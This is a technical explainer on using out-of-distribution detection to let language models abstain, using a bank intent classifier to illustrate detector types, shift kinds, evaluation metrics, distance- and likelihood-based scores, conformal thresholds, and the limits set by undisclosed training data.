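# When out-of-distribution detection can and cannot tell a language model to abstain

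## What a rejector is and what it means to reject unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing that an input comes from a different source than a model's reference examples, which are usually its training data. Suppose a bank further trains a language model to sort customers' messages into a fixed list of requests, such as ordering cheques, paying a bill or asking about an interest rate. Such lists can be long. Banking77, a public dataset for testing these systems, has 77 request types and 13,083 messages, according to *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026). Now a customer asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. No label fits, but the model can only output labels from the list, so it sends the question to the wrong queue, for example the one for blocked accounts.

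Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built a test for this failure in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. It has 150 supported request types from 10 domains, plus queries that fit none of those types. The classifiers they tried sorted the supported requests well but struggled to identify the unsupported ones.

A rejector is a component that decides whether the system uses a model's output or withholds it. A model with a rejector has a reject option, which means it can return no answer and the bank can pass the message to a clerk. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, derived the optimal rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system and described how errors fall as rejections rise. Under that rule, the system answers only when the probability of the most likely class reaches a threshold, which is determined by the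 relative costs of a mistake and a rejection. If a misrouted message costs the bank five times as much as a clerk's time, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% sure.

The rule assumes that the model's probabilities are reliable. That is a large assumption for the medical question, since a model that has only seen bank messages may report 95% for "blocked account", and that figure may be unreliable.

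### Ambiguity and novelty

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject an input. The first, ambiguity rejection, applies to inputs in a region where the model is unreliable, even though the training data may cover that region well. For example, "My card doesn't work" could mean a blocked account or a broken chip, and more training messages of the same kind will not help the model tell which, because the message does not contain that information. A model can also be unreliable because it is too simple for the relationship it has to learn, like a straight line fitted to a curved boundary.

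Novelty rejection is for inputs that differ too much from anything in the training set. Hendrickx and colleagues list several causes. No training set covers every situation, attackers construct inputs to mislead a model, sensors break, and conditions change after the data is collected. For example, the bank might launch a new kind of account, and customers might start asking about it.

To judge whether an input is ambiguous, a rejector needs some information about how inputs relate to answers, which in practice is usually the model's own confidence. To judge whether an input is novel, it needs only information about the training inputs, so a novelty rejector can work without the model. However, the model does not necessarily get unfamiliar inputs wrong.

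### Where the rejector sits

Hendrickx and colleagues sort systems by what passes between the model and the rejector when an input arrives. In a separated architecture nothing does, and the rejector works as a filter in front of the model. Write x for the input, h(x) for the model's prediction, r(x) for the rejector's score and ∅ for no answer. The whole system m is then

m(x) = ∅ if r(x) ≤ 0, and m(x) = h(x) otherwise.

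The filter r does not use the prediction h, and most of its practical appeal follows from that. It works with any model, including one already in service. It saves money when the model is expensive to run, because rejected inputs never reach the model. It is also easy to see why the system refused, because the decision depends only on the input. A bank can build such a filter even if it can only send text to another company's model and read the reply.

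However, a separated rejector often performs worse than it could because it cannot always use the model's mistakes. If the bank's model reliably confuses two kinds of transfer, a filter trained only to recognize bank messages will still accept those messages. Hendrickx and colleagues mention an exception, a system by Asif and Minhas that trains two neural networks jointly, so that the rejector learns during training where the predictor goes wrong and then runs on its own. The drawback therefore comes more from the usual practice of building these filters from the inputs alone than from the architecture.

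A dependent rejector, written r(x, h), receives information from the model as well as the input, most simply the confidence of the model's prediction. This makes ambiguity rejection possible, but the rejector can only be as good as the confidence measure. An integrated rejector is part of the model itself. For the bank, this could be a 78th label, "none of these", which the model learns along with the other 77. Training the predictor and rejector together can give better results than either of the other designs, but it requires detailed knowledge of the model and sometimes a new training algorithm.

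### Two senses of "model-agnostic"

A model-agnostic rejector judges the input by comparing it with reference examples and ignores the model's prediction. In the strict sense, it uses nothing from the model, which makes it a separated rejector. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each prompt through three text encoders and compares the result with a reference collection drawn from about 40,000 safe prompts. The encoders are separate models that turn each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The operator could replace the language model behind this filter without changing the filter.

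In the looser sense, the rejector ignores the model's prediction but uses its internal representations, the lists of numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, measure how far a LLaMA model's representation at the last token (a word or piece of a word) lies from those of familiar examples. One of their measures is the Mahalanobis distance, which scales the distance from the mean of the examples by how much they vary in each direction. Under Hendrickx and colleagues' definitions, this is a dependent rejector because it uses properties of the predictor. The operator therefore needs access to the model's internals and has to recompute the representations of the familiar examples whenever the model changes.

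Most work on language models uses the looser sense, which is not always clearly separate from using the answer itself. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) suggests averaging a model's internal states over the tokens it has generated, which makes the score depend on the answer as well as the question. Some papers use the term "model-agnostic" even more loosely. *Improving LLM Reliability through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (2026) applies it to a layer that attaches to existing language models without retraining them. This usage describes how the layer is installed and leaves open what information the layer uses.

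### Which training data

"Unlike the training data" has a fairly clear meaning for a small classifier with one training set. The meaning is less clear for a language model, which developers train in stages on very different material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages. During pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples from across the internet over weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Fine-tuning, which can be part of post-training or a later step by someone else, means training the model on additional data to suit it to a specific task or make it more useful in general. The bank's training on a few thousand labelled messages is supervised fine-tuning for a specific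 task.

An input is out-of-distribution only relative to a chosen reference distribution, the source of the examples that the detector treats as familiar. At least three distributions could serve as the reference, and the same input can be familiar under one and unfamiliar under another. A question about medicines is unlike the bank's messages, but it is almost certainly ordinary by the standard of the pre-training data, which probably contains many like it.

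### Kinds of shift

Inputs can depart from the reference distribution in more than one way. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates covariate shift, where the inputs change but the set of correct labels stays the same, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. For the bank's model, a request in heavy slang to pay a bill is a covariate shift, while a question about a mortgage is a semantic shift if no label covers mortgages. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) makes much the same distinction for text, but calls the first kind background shift. Going from film reviews to book reviews changes the background ("movie" becomes "book"), but the words of praise stay about the same. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift.

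A rejector should stop the model from answering under a semantic shift, because every available answer is wrong, but the model may still answer correctly under a covariate shift. Yang and colleagues note that researchers more often use covariate shifts to test how well a model generalises. Arora and colleagues point out that a detector that scores how probable the input is responds to both kinds of shift, because the probability of a text depends on both its style and its subject. Such a detector may therefore give the slang and the mortgage question similar scores.

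Researchers also grade shifts by size. Near shift is a new class or source within the same domain, and far shift is a different domain or task. Liu and colleagues illustrate near shift with a system trained on requests about transfers that receives one about an account balance. Their example of far shift is a film-review sentiment classifier that receives "Who was the first American in space?" Near shift is usually harder to detect, and the unfamiliar class can closely resemble a familiar one. *Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) tests detectors by withholding 5 of 15 banking request types from training. The withheld types include "balance", while "bill_balance" stays in training.

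The medical question is a far shift, so it is a convenient example but perhaps not a typical problem. Arora and colleagues exclude changes of task from their experiments, reasoning that users mostly know what a system is for. A bank should probably worry more about the mortgage question than the medical one.

### How researchers measure a rejector

A detector gives each input a score, higher for less familiar inputs, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores above a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three familiar bank messages score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar messages score 3 and 5, the unfamiliar message scores higher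 in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

An operator has to pick a threshold, though, and a detector with a respectable AUROC can still offer only poor ones. The false alarm rate at fixed recall measures how the detector performs at a particular threshold. Recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable inputs that it flags. For example, an operator might test a detector on 100 foreign messages and 1,000 bank messages, lowering the threshold until it flags 95 of the foreign ones. If it then also flags 80 bank messages, the false alarm rate at 95% recall is 8%.

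Papers differ on which class they call "positive", so error rates with similar names can measure different things. Ganguly and colleagues treat harmful prompts as positive and report the share of safe prompts flagged when the system catches 95% of harmful ones. Arora and colleagues likewise report the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues treat the unfamiliar class as negative, so their FAR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones. Using the Mahalanobis distance with the smallest LLaMA model before any fine-tuning, they report an AUROC of 0.896 and a FAR@95 of 0.568 on near shift between banking requests. At that threshold, the detector flags 5% of legitimate requests and misses more than half of the unfamiliar ones. Misreading FAR@95 as a false-alarm rate would suggest that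 it flags more than half of the legitimate requests. The AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, as long as the scores are reversed when the classes are swapped.

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, recommends reporting it alongside accuracy. Without coverage, a reader can't tell whether a system raised its accuracy by answering almost nothing. Say the bank's model gets 100 of 1,000 messages wrong, and a rejector withholds its answers to 100 messages, 60 of which it got wrong. Coverage is 90%, and accuracy on the answered messages rises from 90% to about 95.6%. If the rejector had picked its 100 messages at random, it would have caught about 10 errors, and accuracy would have stayed at about 90%.

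The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) extends that comparison to every level of coverage. Researchers use it for selective generation, which means keeping the outputs that are likely to be good and withholding the rest. They withhold outputs one at a time, most suspicious first, and track the average quality of what remains. They then compare the area under that curve with the areas for random withholding and for an oracle that always withholds the worst output next. In the form that *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives,

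PRR = (area for the detector − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random).

Malinin and Gales (2020) explain in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* that a PRR of 1 is optimal, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means the detector tends to withhold good answers first. For example, a detector might withhold four answers one at a time in the order wrong, right, wrong, right. The share of right answers among those remaining starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.67, 0.5 and 1, an average of 0.67. The oracle withholds both wrong answers first and averages 0.79, while random withholding averages 0.5. The PRR is the detector's gain over random withholding divided by the oracle's gain, or about 0.57.

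That figure depends on how many answers are withheld. *ReDAct* (2026), which concerns software agents that defer some decisions to a larger model, computes the ratio only up to 50% rejection, because withholding nearly everything inflates the quality of what is left. The same cut-off would lower the PRR in the small case from 0.57 to 0.25, so ratios from papers with different cut-offs are not comparable. Unlike the AUROC described above, the PRR measures how well a detector finds bad answers, whether or not the questions are unfamiliar. The AUROC is also commonly used to measure how well a score separates correct from incorrect predictions, and Wen and colleagues list it for that purpose.

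### The positions in dispute

Sceptics hold that a general-purpose language model has no usable reference distribution because its pre-training data is extremely large and usually not public. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) describe the data this way in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. Others think rejectors suit models fine-tuned for one task, because the operator has the reference examples. They can cite the detection results of Liu and colleagues and of *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024). Ganguly and colleagues would ignore the model's training data, collect examples of accepted use, and flag anything that departs from them.

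## How a detector scores an input against reference examples

Most detectors follow the same steps, whichever reference distribution the operator chooses. The operator collects reference examples, turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and fits a description of the set. The operator then scores each new input against that description and sets a threshold above which the system gives no answer. A few methods skip the vectors and score how probable the text is.

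For the bank, the reference examples could be the few thousand messages it used for fine-tuning. It should hold some back from the fitting to set the threshold. The set should also include rare but legitimate requests, since the detector has no other information about which requests are acceptable.

### From texts to vectors

A language model computes a vector for every token, and the operator has to turn these into one vector for the whole text. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, average the vectors from a model's final layer. If hᵢ is the vector of the i-th token and L is the number of tokens, then

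z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L.

Liu and colleagues instead use the last token. In a model that processes text from left to right, only that token's vector can reflect the whole text.

Averaging can erase the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) give an example with two-token texts. Each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All of them average to about (0, 0), so no method that uses only the averages can separate them. They instead learn weighted averages, which can keep such differences. On a news summarizer, with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar articles, their detector wrongly accepted 4.67% of unfamiliar texts, against 27.84% for the next best method. For a translation model the figures were 70.37% and 77.08%, so better averaging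 is not enough for every model.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance describes the reference set by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together. The squared distance of a new vector z is

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

When the coordinates vary independently, the squared Mahalanobis distance is calculated by dividing each coordinate's squared deviation from the mean by its variance and adding the results. Suppose each bank message is a vector of two numbers, with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. Point A at (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9/4 = 2.25, and point B at (0, 1.5) has 2.25/0.25 = 9. B is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, 1.5 against 3, but it is more unusual because the reference messages hardly vary in its direction.

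*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that this is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) and computing how likely the new point is under it. If the messages are Gaussian, their squared distances in two dimensions follow a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so 95% of them fall below 5.99 and 99% below 9.21. A is well below both cut-offs, while B is above the 95% cut-off but below the 99% one, since about 1.1% of familiar messages would lie at least as far out.

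The Gaussian assumption can fail badly. Suppose half the bank's messages cluster around (−5, 0) and the other half around (5, 0). The mean is then (0, 0), so a new input there gets a distance of zero, the most familiar score possible, even though the bank has no messages there. An operator with labelled messages can compute a separate mean for each request type, usually with a shared covariance matrix, and take the distance to the nearest mean. This still assumes that each type forms a single, roughly elliptical cluster. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports that the classes in an image classifier's vectors failed a statistical test for being Gaussian.

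The covariance matrix also takes a lot of data to estimate. For vectors of 768 numbers, it has 295,296 distinct entries. With fewer reference examples than dimensions, the matrix has no inverse, so the formula does not work without adjustment. This may explain why, when Liu and colleagues gave a LLaMA model one training example per class of film review, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.5, while cosine distance reached 0.954.

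Even with enough data, the result depends heavily on the model that supplies the vectors. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, ran the same detector on many image models and found that it worked well on some and poorly on others. This is partly because dividing by variance gives the most weight to directions in which familiar examples barely differ, and those directions sometimes carry most of the useful signal. The lengths of the vectors also matter, because large differences in length can dominate the covariance matrix. To adjust for this, they rescale each vector z to z/‖z‖^β, where ‖z‖ is its length. A β of 0 leaves the vectors unchanged and a β of 1 gives them all the same length, but the best value varied by model and dataset. They did not test text models, but there is little reason to expect the detector to work more consistently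 across those.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

A text can be far from the reference mean for reasons that have nothing to do with the reference domain. It might just be very long. The relative Mahalanobis distance tries to correct for this by subtracting the distance to a broader background set:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z),

where MD₀ uses the mean and covariance of the background. In the two-point example, give the background mean (0, 0) and variances 9 and 9. A's background distance is 9/9 = 1 and B's is 2.25/9 = 0.25, so their relative scores are 2.25 − 1 = 1.25 and 9 − 0.25 = 8.75.

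These scores need new cut-offs because the subtraction changes their distribution. Reusing 5.99 and 9.21, which apply to the plain distance, would give the same verdicts as before. If familiar messages follow the fitted Gaussian, 95% of their relative scores fall below about 4.7 and 99% below about 7.4. B's score is above both, so the background makes it look somewhat more suspicious than it did before.

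The larger benefit comes from directions in which the reference and background sets vary alike. A third coordinate, perhaps one that tracks message length, might have mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets. If A has a value of 3 there, its plain distance rises from 2.25 to 11.25, which puts it further out than B. Its relative score stays at 1.25, because the extra 9 appears in both terms and cancels.

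*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method, reports this pattern in a near-shift test between two sets of small photographs. Familiar and unfamiliar images differed in the 120 directions with the greatest variance. They looked alike in the remaining directions, which still made up much of the total distance. Subtracting the background distance raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811. On Larson and colleagues' customer requests, with vectors from a language model that had not been fine-tuned, the AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.920. Fine-tuning removed the advantage, possibly because it had already suppressed the uninformative directions.

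The choice of background determines which kinds of oddness cancel out. Ren, Fort and colleagues used the whole training set without its class labels, while Ren, Luo and colleagues used C4, a large collection of web text. Either way, using the method means assuming that a text is not worth flagging if it is equally odd compared with the reference examples and with the background. That seems reasonable for a long message but less so for a corrupted one.

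### Cosine and nearest-neighbour distance

Other detectors keep the reference vectors themselves and measure how close the new input comes to them. Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

cos(z, zᵢ) = (z · zᵢ) / (‖z‖ ‖zᵢ‖).

A common score is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the input's vector and any reference example's vector. This works only if a vector's direction reflects the text's meaning. Liu and colleagues argue that it does in LLaMA models, whose vectors spread out in many directions. In older models such as BERT, the vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have vectors with similar directions.

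The nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues scales every vector to length 1 and scores an input by its distance to the k-th closest reference example:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(z, zᵢ), so with k = 1 this method ranks inputs exactly as the cosine score does. A larger k protects against stray reference examples. If the bank's reference set included one medical question by mistake, every similar medical question would be scored as familiar with k = 1. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for one image dataset and k = 200 for another.

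Nearest-neighbour distance needs no Gaussian assumption, and it handles the two separate clusters correctly because the empty point between them is far from every message. However, it needs a dense reference set. A legitimate kind of request with only three examples will look unfamiliar when k is 50. On images, Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method wrongly accepted 29.15% of unfamiliar inputs when it accepted 95% of familiar ones, compared with 37.94% for the Mahalanobis distance on the same model. Results on text are mixed. In Hofmann and colleagues' summarization tests, Mahalanobis distance did better on vectors of the input, with an average AUROC of 0.884 against 0.804 for nearest neighbours, but nearest neighbours did slightly better on vectors of the model's output, with 0.885 against 0.860.

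### One-class and binary classifiers

A one-class classifier learns a boundary around the reference examples without seeing any unfamiliar ones. In Deep SVDD, a widely used version, a neural network φ learns to map reference examples close to a fixed centre c, and the score is the squared distance from that centre:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖².

The method assumes that a network can map familiar examples into a small region while other inputs stay outside it, but nothing in the training keeps other inputs out. In the extreme case, the network maps every input to c, which satisfies the training objective perfectly but detects nothing. Designers restrict the network to prevent this. Milder versions are harder to notice. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* warns that a boundary that is too loose leaves anomalies undetected. Still, learning a boundary can be easier than estimating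 how common every kind of text is, because flexible methods for estimating this need exponentially more examples as the number of dimensions grows. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests on input vectors, Deep SVDD had an average AUROC of 0.916, better than the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances.

If the operator has background text, a binary classifier can learn to tell it from the reference examples. Ren, Luo and colleagues use logistic regression, whose score is

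s(z) = w · z + b,

where the training sets the weights w and the constant b so that higher scores mean the text more probably comes from the background. This is closely related to the relative Mahalanobis distance. If the reference and background sets have the same covariance matrix, the squared terms in the two distances cancel and leave a formula of exactly this form.

The binary classifier depends more than the other methods on unfamiliar inputs resembling the background. Suppose the bank uses web pages as background. The easiest difference to learn may be that customers write short questions in the first person. The classifier could then separate the two sets almost perfectly and still accept the question about medicines, which is written the same way. Other companies' customer messages would be a better background, if the bank could get them.

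### Probability, and why it misleads

It may seem simpler to ask how probable a text is under a model of the reference data and reject it if the answer is low. A language model gives the probability of each token given the ones before it, and multiplying these gives the likelihood of the whole text. Perplexity averages over the T tokens:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

If a text's four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its likelihood is 1/64 and its perplexity is about 2.8. Repeating the pattern to make eight tokens lowers the likelihood to 1/4,096 but leaves the perplexity unchanged. Perplexity therefore avoids raw likelihood's penalty on longer texts. Researchers also compute perplexity on the model's answer instead of the input, but a rejector that does this is no longer model-agnostic.

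Both scores rely on the assumption that unfamiliar data is improbable, which can fail for image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a more probable image. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers averaged 2.39, so the model gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihood, by about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. Two other kinds of image model showed the same effect. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to the photographs.

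Later researchers have offered several explanations, one of which is that the most probable outcome may not be a typical one. If a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable single sequence is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails. But all heads comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, because it is a single sequence and trillions of others have ten tails. A detector that rejects improbable sequences would always accept all heads. On this view, a detector should look for likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low.

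*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) rejects this explanation for the image results. We would not expect a collection of animal and vehicle photographs to include a house number, however large it grew. A correct model would therefore give house numbers zero probability, so their high likelihood is an error in the model.

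Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, describe how such an error can survive training. Image models output a density, which must be multiplied by the size of a region to give a probability. A region with a density of 1,000 and a width of one millionth holds only a thousandth of the probability. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they can occupy a very thin region with high density but negligible total probability. The model then almost never generates such images, and the mistake barely affects its training loss. This also explains why models trained on complex images assign high densities to simple ones, but not the reverse. Zhang and colleagues' explanation seems compatible with this one, since a high density in the wrong place is still an error. Kamkari and colleagues propose accepting an input only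 if its density is high and the region around it is not too thin.

Language models assign probabilities to sequences of tokens, so the argument about density does not apply to them directly. Their likelihoods still fail as detection scores, partly because longer texts tend to get lower likelihoods. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, the familiar texts were long newsgroup posts and the unfamiliar ones were short film-review sentences. Raw likelihood from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.008, meaning that it rated the unfamiliar text as more familiar in almost every pair. Perplexity removes the effect of length but can still mislead. The summarizer that Ren, Luo and colleagues trained on BBC articles had lower perplexity on its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles than on its summaries of BBC articles.

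*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several proposed corrections, among them adjusting for the complexity of the input and testing for typicality. The most practical one for language models is probably the likelihood ratio between a base model and its fine-tuned version:

LR(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x).

Suppose a request to stop a cheque has a likelihood of 10⁻²⁰ under the base model and 10⁻¹⁴ under the bank's fine-tuned model, while the question about medicines has likelihoods of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹³. Under the fine-tuned model alone, the medical question is ten times more likely than the request. Dividing the base model's likelihood by the fine-tuned model's gives one millionth for the request and 10 for the medical question. A lower ratio indicates a closer match to the bank's data, so the request now ranks as the closer match,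 because fine-tuning made it far more probable and the medical question less so.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics, shows that the best possible test uses the ratio of an input's probability under the unfamiliar source to its probability under the familiar one. The operator does not know the unfamiliar source, so they use the base model instead, assuming that unfamiliar inputs look like ordinary language. That assumption fails for spam text messages with deliberate misspellings, on which *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* reports an AUROC of 0.866 for the ratio and 0.960 for raw likelihood.

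### Setting the threshold

The chi-square cut-offs are convenient thresholds, but their accuracy depends on the Gaussian assumption. It is safer to score the messages held back earlier and use a quantile of their scores as the threshold. With 1,000 such messages and a target false alarm rate of 5%, the operator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 950th. Reusing the messages from the fitting would tend to set the threshold too low, because the Gaussian fits them more closely than it fits new messages.

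Conformal calibration turns this into a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give each new input a p-value based on n calibration examples. With higher scores for less familiar inputs, the formula is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration examples that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1),

and the system rejects x if p(x) is at most α, the chosen false alarm rate. Suppose the bank has 999 calibration messages and 10 of them score 9 or more. Point B, with a score of 9, gets a p-value of 11/1,000 = 0.011, so the system rejects it at a 5% rate and accepts it at 1%. A small calibration set limits what is possible. With 10 messages the p-value can never fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, so a system with a 5% target would never reject anything.

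A new message from the same source as the calibration messages triggers a false alarm with probability at most α, regardless of the shape of the data or the quality of the detector. Its score is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of n + 1 scores, so if α is 5%, its chance of landing in the top 5% is at most 5%.

This probability is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but a bank has only one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) illustrates the variation by calibrating the same detector on 53 separate sets of images. Across calibration sets, the actual false alarm rate follows a Beta distribution. With 99 calibration messages and a 5% target, its standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points, so an unlucky bank could have a rate of 8%. With 9,999 messages,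 the standard deviation falls to about 0.2 points. Bates and colleagues also give a stricter version that keeps the false alarm rate below the target for, say, 90% of calibration sets. This version rejects inputs less often, so it also catches fewer unfamiliar ones.

Conformal calibration limits a detector's false alarm rate but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs it catches. For example, a detector that ignores the text and outputs a random number can be calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate, but it will catch only about 5% of unfamiliar inputs. Catching more depends on the score itself. Zhang and colleagues proved that for essentially any detector, there are sources of unfamiliar inputs on which it does no better than chance, even if it uses the exact distribution of the familiar data.

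In the two-number example, all points on an ellipse around the mean have the same Mahalanobis distance. Suppose a new source moves each familiar message along its ellipse to the positive half of the first axis. The new messages all lie on one line and are plainly different from the old ones, but their scores have exactly the same distribution, so the AUROC is 0.5. An operator can therefore claim a good catch rate only for the kinds of unfamiliar input they have tested.

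The false alarm guarantee also holds only for data like the calibration set, so it no longer applies if customers start writing in a new style. And it limits only the average rate over all familiar messages. The bank could meet its 5% target while rejecting 32% of messages from the 10% of customers who write in a second language and 2% from everyone else.

### What access each method needs

The distance methods and both kinds of classifier need vectors. The operator can take these from the language model itself if its weights can be downloaded, but not if the only access is through an API (an interface for sending text to another company's model) that returns only text. Perplexity and the likelihood ratio need only the probability of each token in the input, though the ratio needs it from both the base and the fine-tuned model. The operator can't compute either score with an API that reports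 probabilities only for the tokens it generates.

The operator can avoid this problem by running a separate text encoder, which is a smaller, openly available model, on each input and applying any of the vector methods to its output, much as Ganguly and colleagues do. This can work very well for far shifts. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* cites near-perfect results from distances computed with RoBERTa, a small model from 2019. The bank could do something similar for the likelihood ratio by fine-tuning a small open model on its own messages and comparing its likelihoods with those of the original model.

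In both cases the score depends on how the substitute represents the input, and that representation may miss distinctions that matter for the main model's task. An encoder trained to group texts by topic might give nearly the same vector to "cancel my transfer" and "don't cancel my transfer". If the bank's reference set contains only the first kind of request, the detector would then score the second as familiar.

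## Why a general-purpose model may have no usable reference distribution

Every detector described so far starts from a sample of familiar text. The bank has one because it chose the messages it used for fine-tuning. Suppose it also puts a general-purpose assistant on its website, built on another company's model, and wants to withhold the assistant's answer when a question is unlike the model's training data. To do this, it needs a sample of that data, which the developer has not released. Vazhentsev and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to fit a Mahalanobis distance for such models. They also noted that even if the developer released the data, the model would probably handle some of the tasks in it badly, so a close match to the data would not mean that the answer was good.

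### What developers disclose

The newest figures for leading models are ranges. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, as does Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5. That is the highest range on the form, so the true figures could be 11 trillion or 100 trillion. Some developers are more exact. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training data. If the messages in Banking77 average 15 tokens, that dataset has about 200,000 tokens, and Kimi K2's pre-training data is about 80 million times as large.

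A detector needs only a sample of the training data, so size alone would not stop anyone from building one. But outsiders can't sample data they can't see. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and describes the rest by category, including private data from partners, conversations with users of its products, text generated by its earlier models and examples written by professionals. Anthropic's list is similar and also includes physical texts it acquired.

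Both companies published these summaries because the European Union's AI Act requires them. The AI Accountability Lab's running assessment, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had found 80 summaries by early December 2026 and listed another 46 models that seemed to need one. It grades GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The best grades mostly go to smaller developers with open models, such as the Swiss AI Initiative. In August, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most providers named Common Crawl without saying which version, and that none listed the specific websites they had crawled. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that the first filings under a similar California law were also broad descriptions.

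A company can publish a model's weights and still disclose little about its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed the size, languages and subject areas of their training data, gave a third party access to it, and described it well enough for others to reproduce it. The average score was 15%, and eight companies scored zero. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which all release weights, met only the size criterion. IBM met all five criteria, so secrecy is partly a choice, though Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason for it.

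Without a sample, the bank can't fit or calibrate a detector. Even testing a detector is difficult, because it requires inputs known to be unfamiliar to the model. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. The model may therefore have been trained on a public benchmark that seems new to the bank.

Developers have their own data, so they could build the detector and sell access to its scores. They would still have to choose a sample, and its size matters. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a corpus as large as Kimi K2's contains 15.5 billion of them, and a random sample of a million includes one in 15,500. A subject with 1,000 documents has about a 94% chance of being absent from that sample, although 1,000 documents may be plenty for the model to learn from. A nearest-neighbour detector could then flag questions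 on a subject the model has learned well. The Mahalanobis distance needs fewer examples, but a single mean poorly describes a mixture of computer code, recipes and court judgments.

### Which data counts as training data

Suppose a developer published everything. The bank would then have to decide which part of it to treat as familiar.

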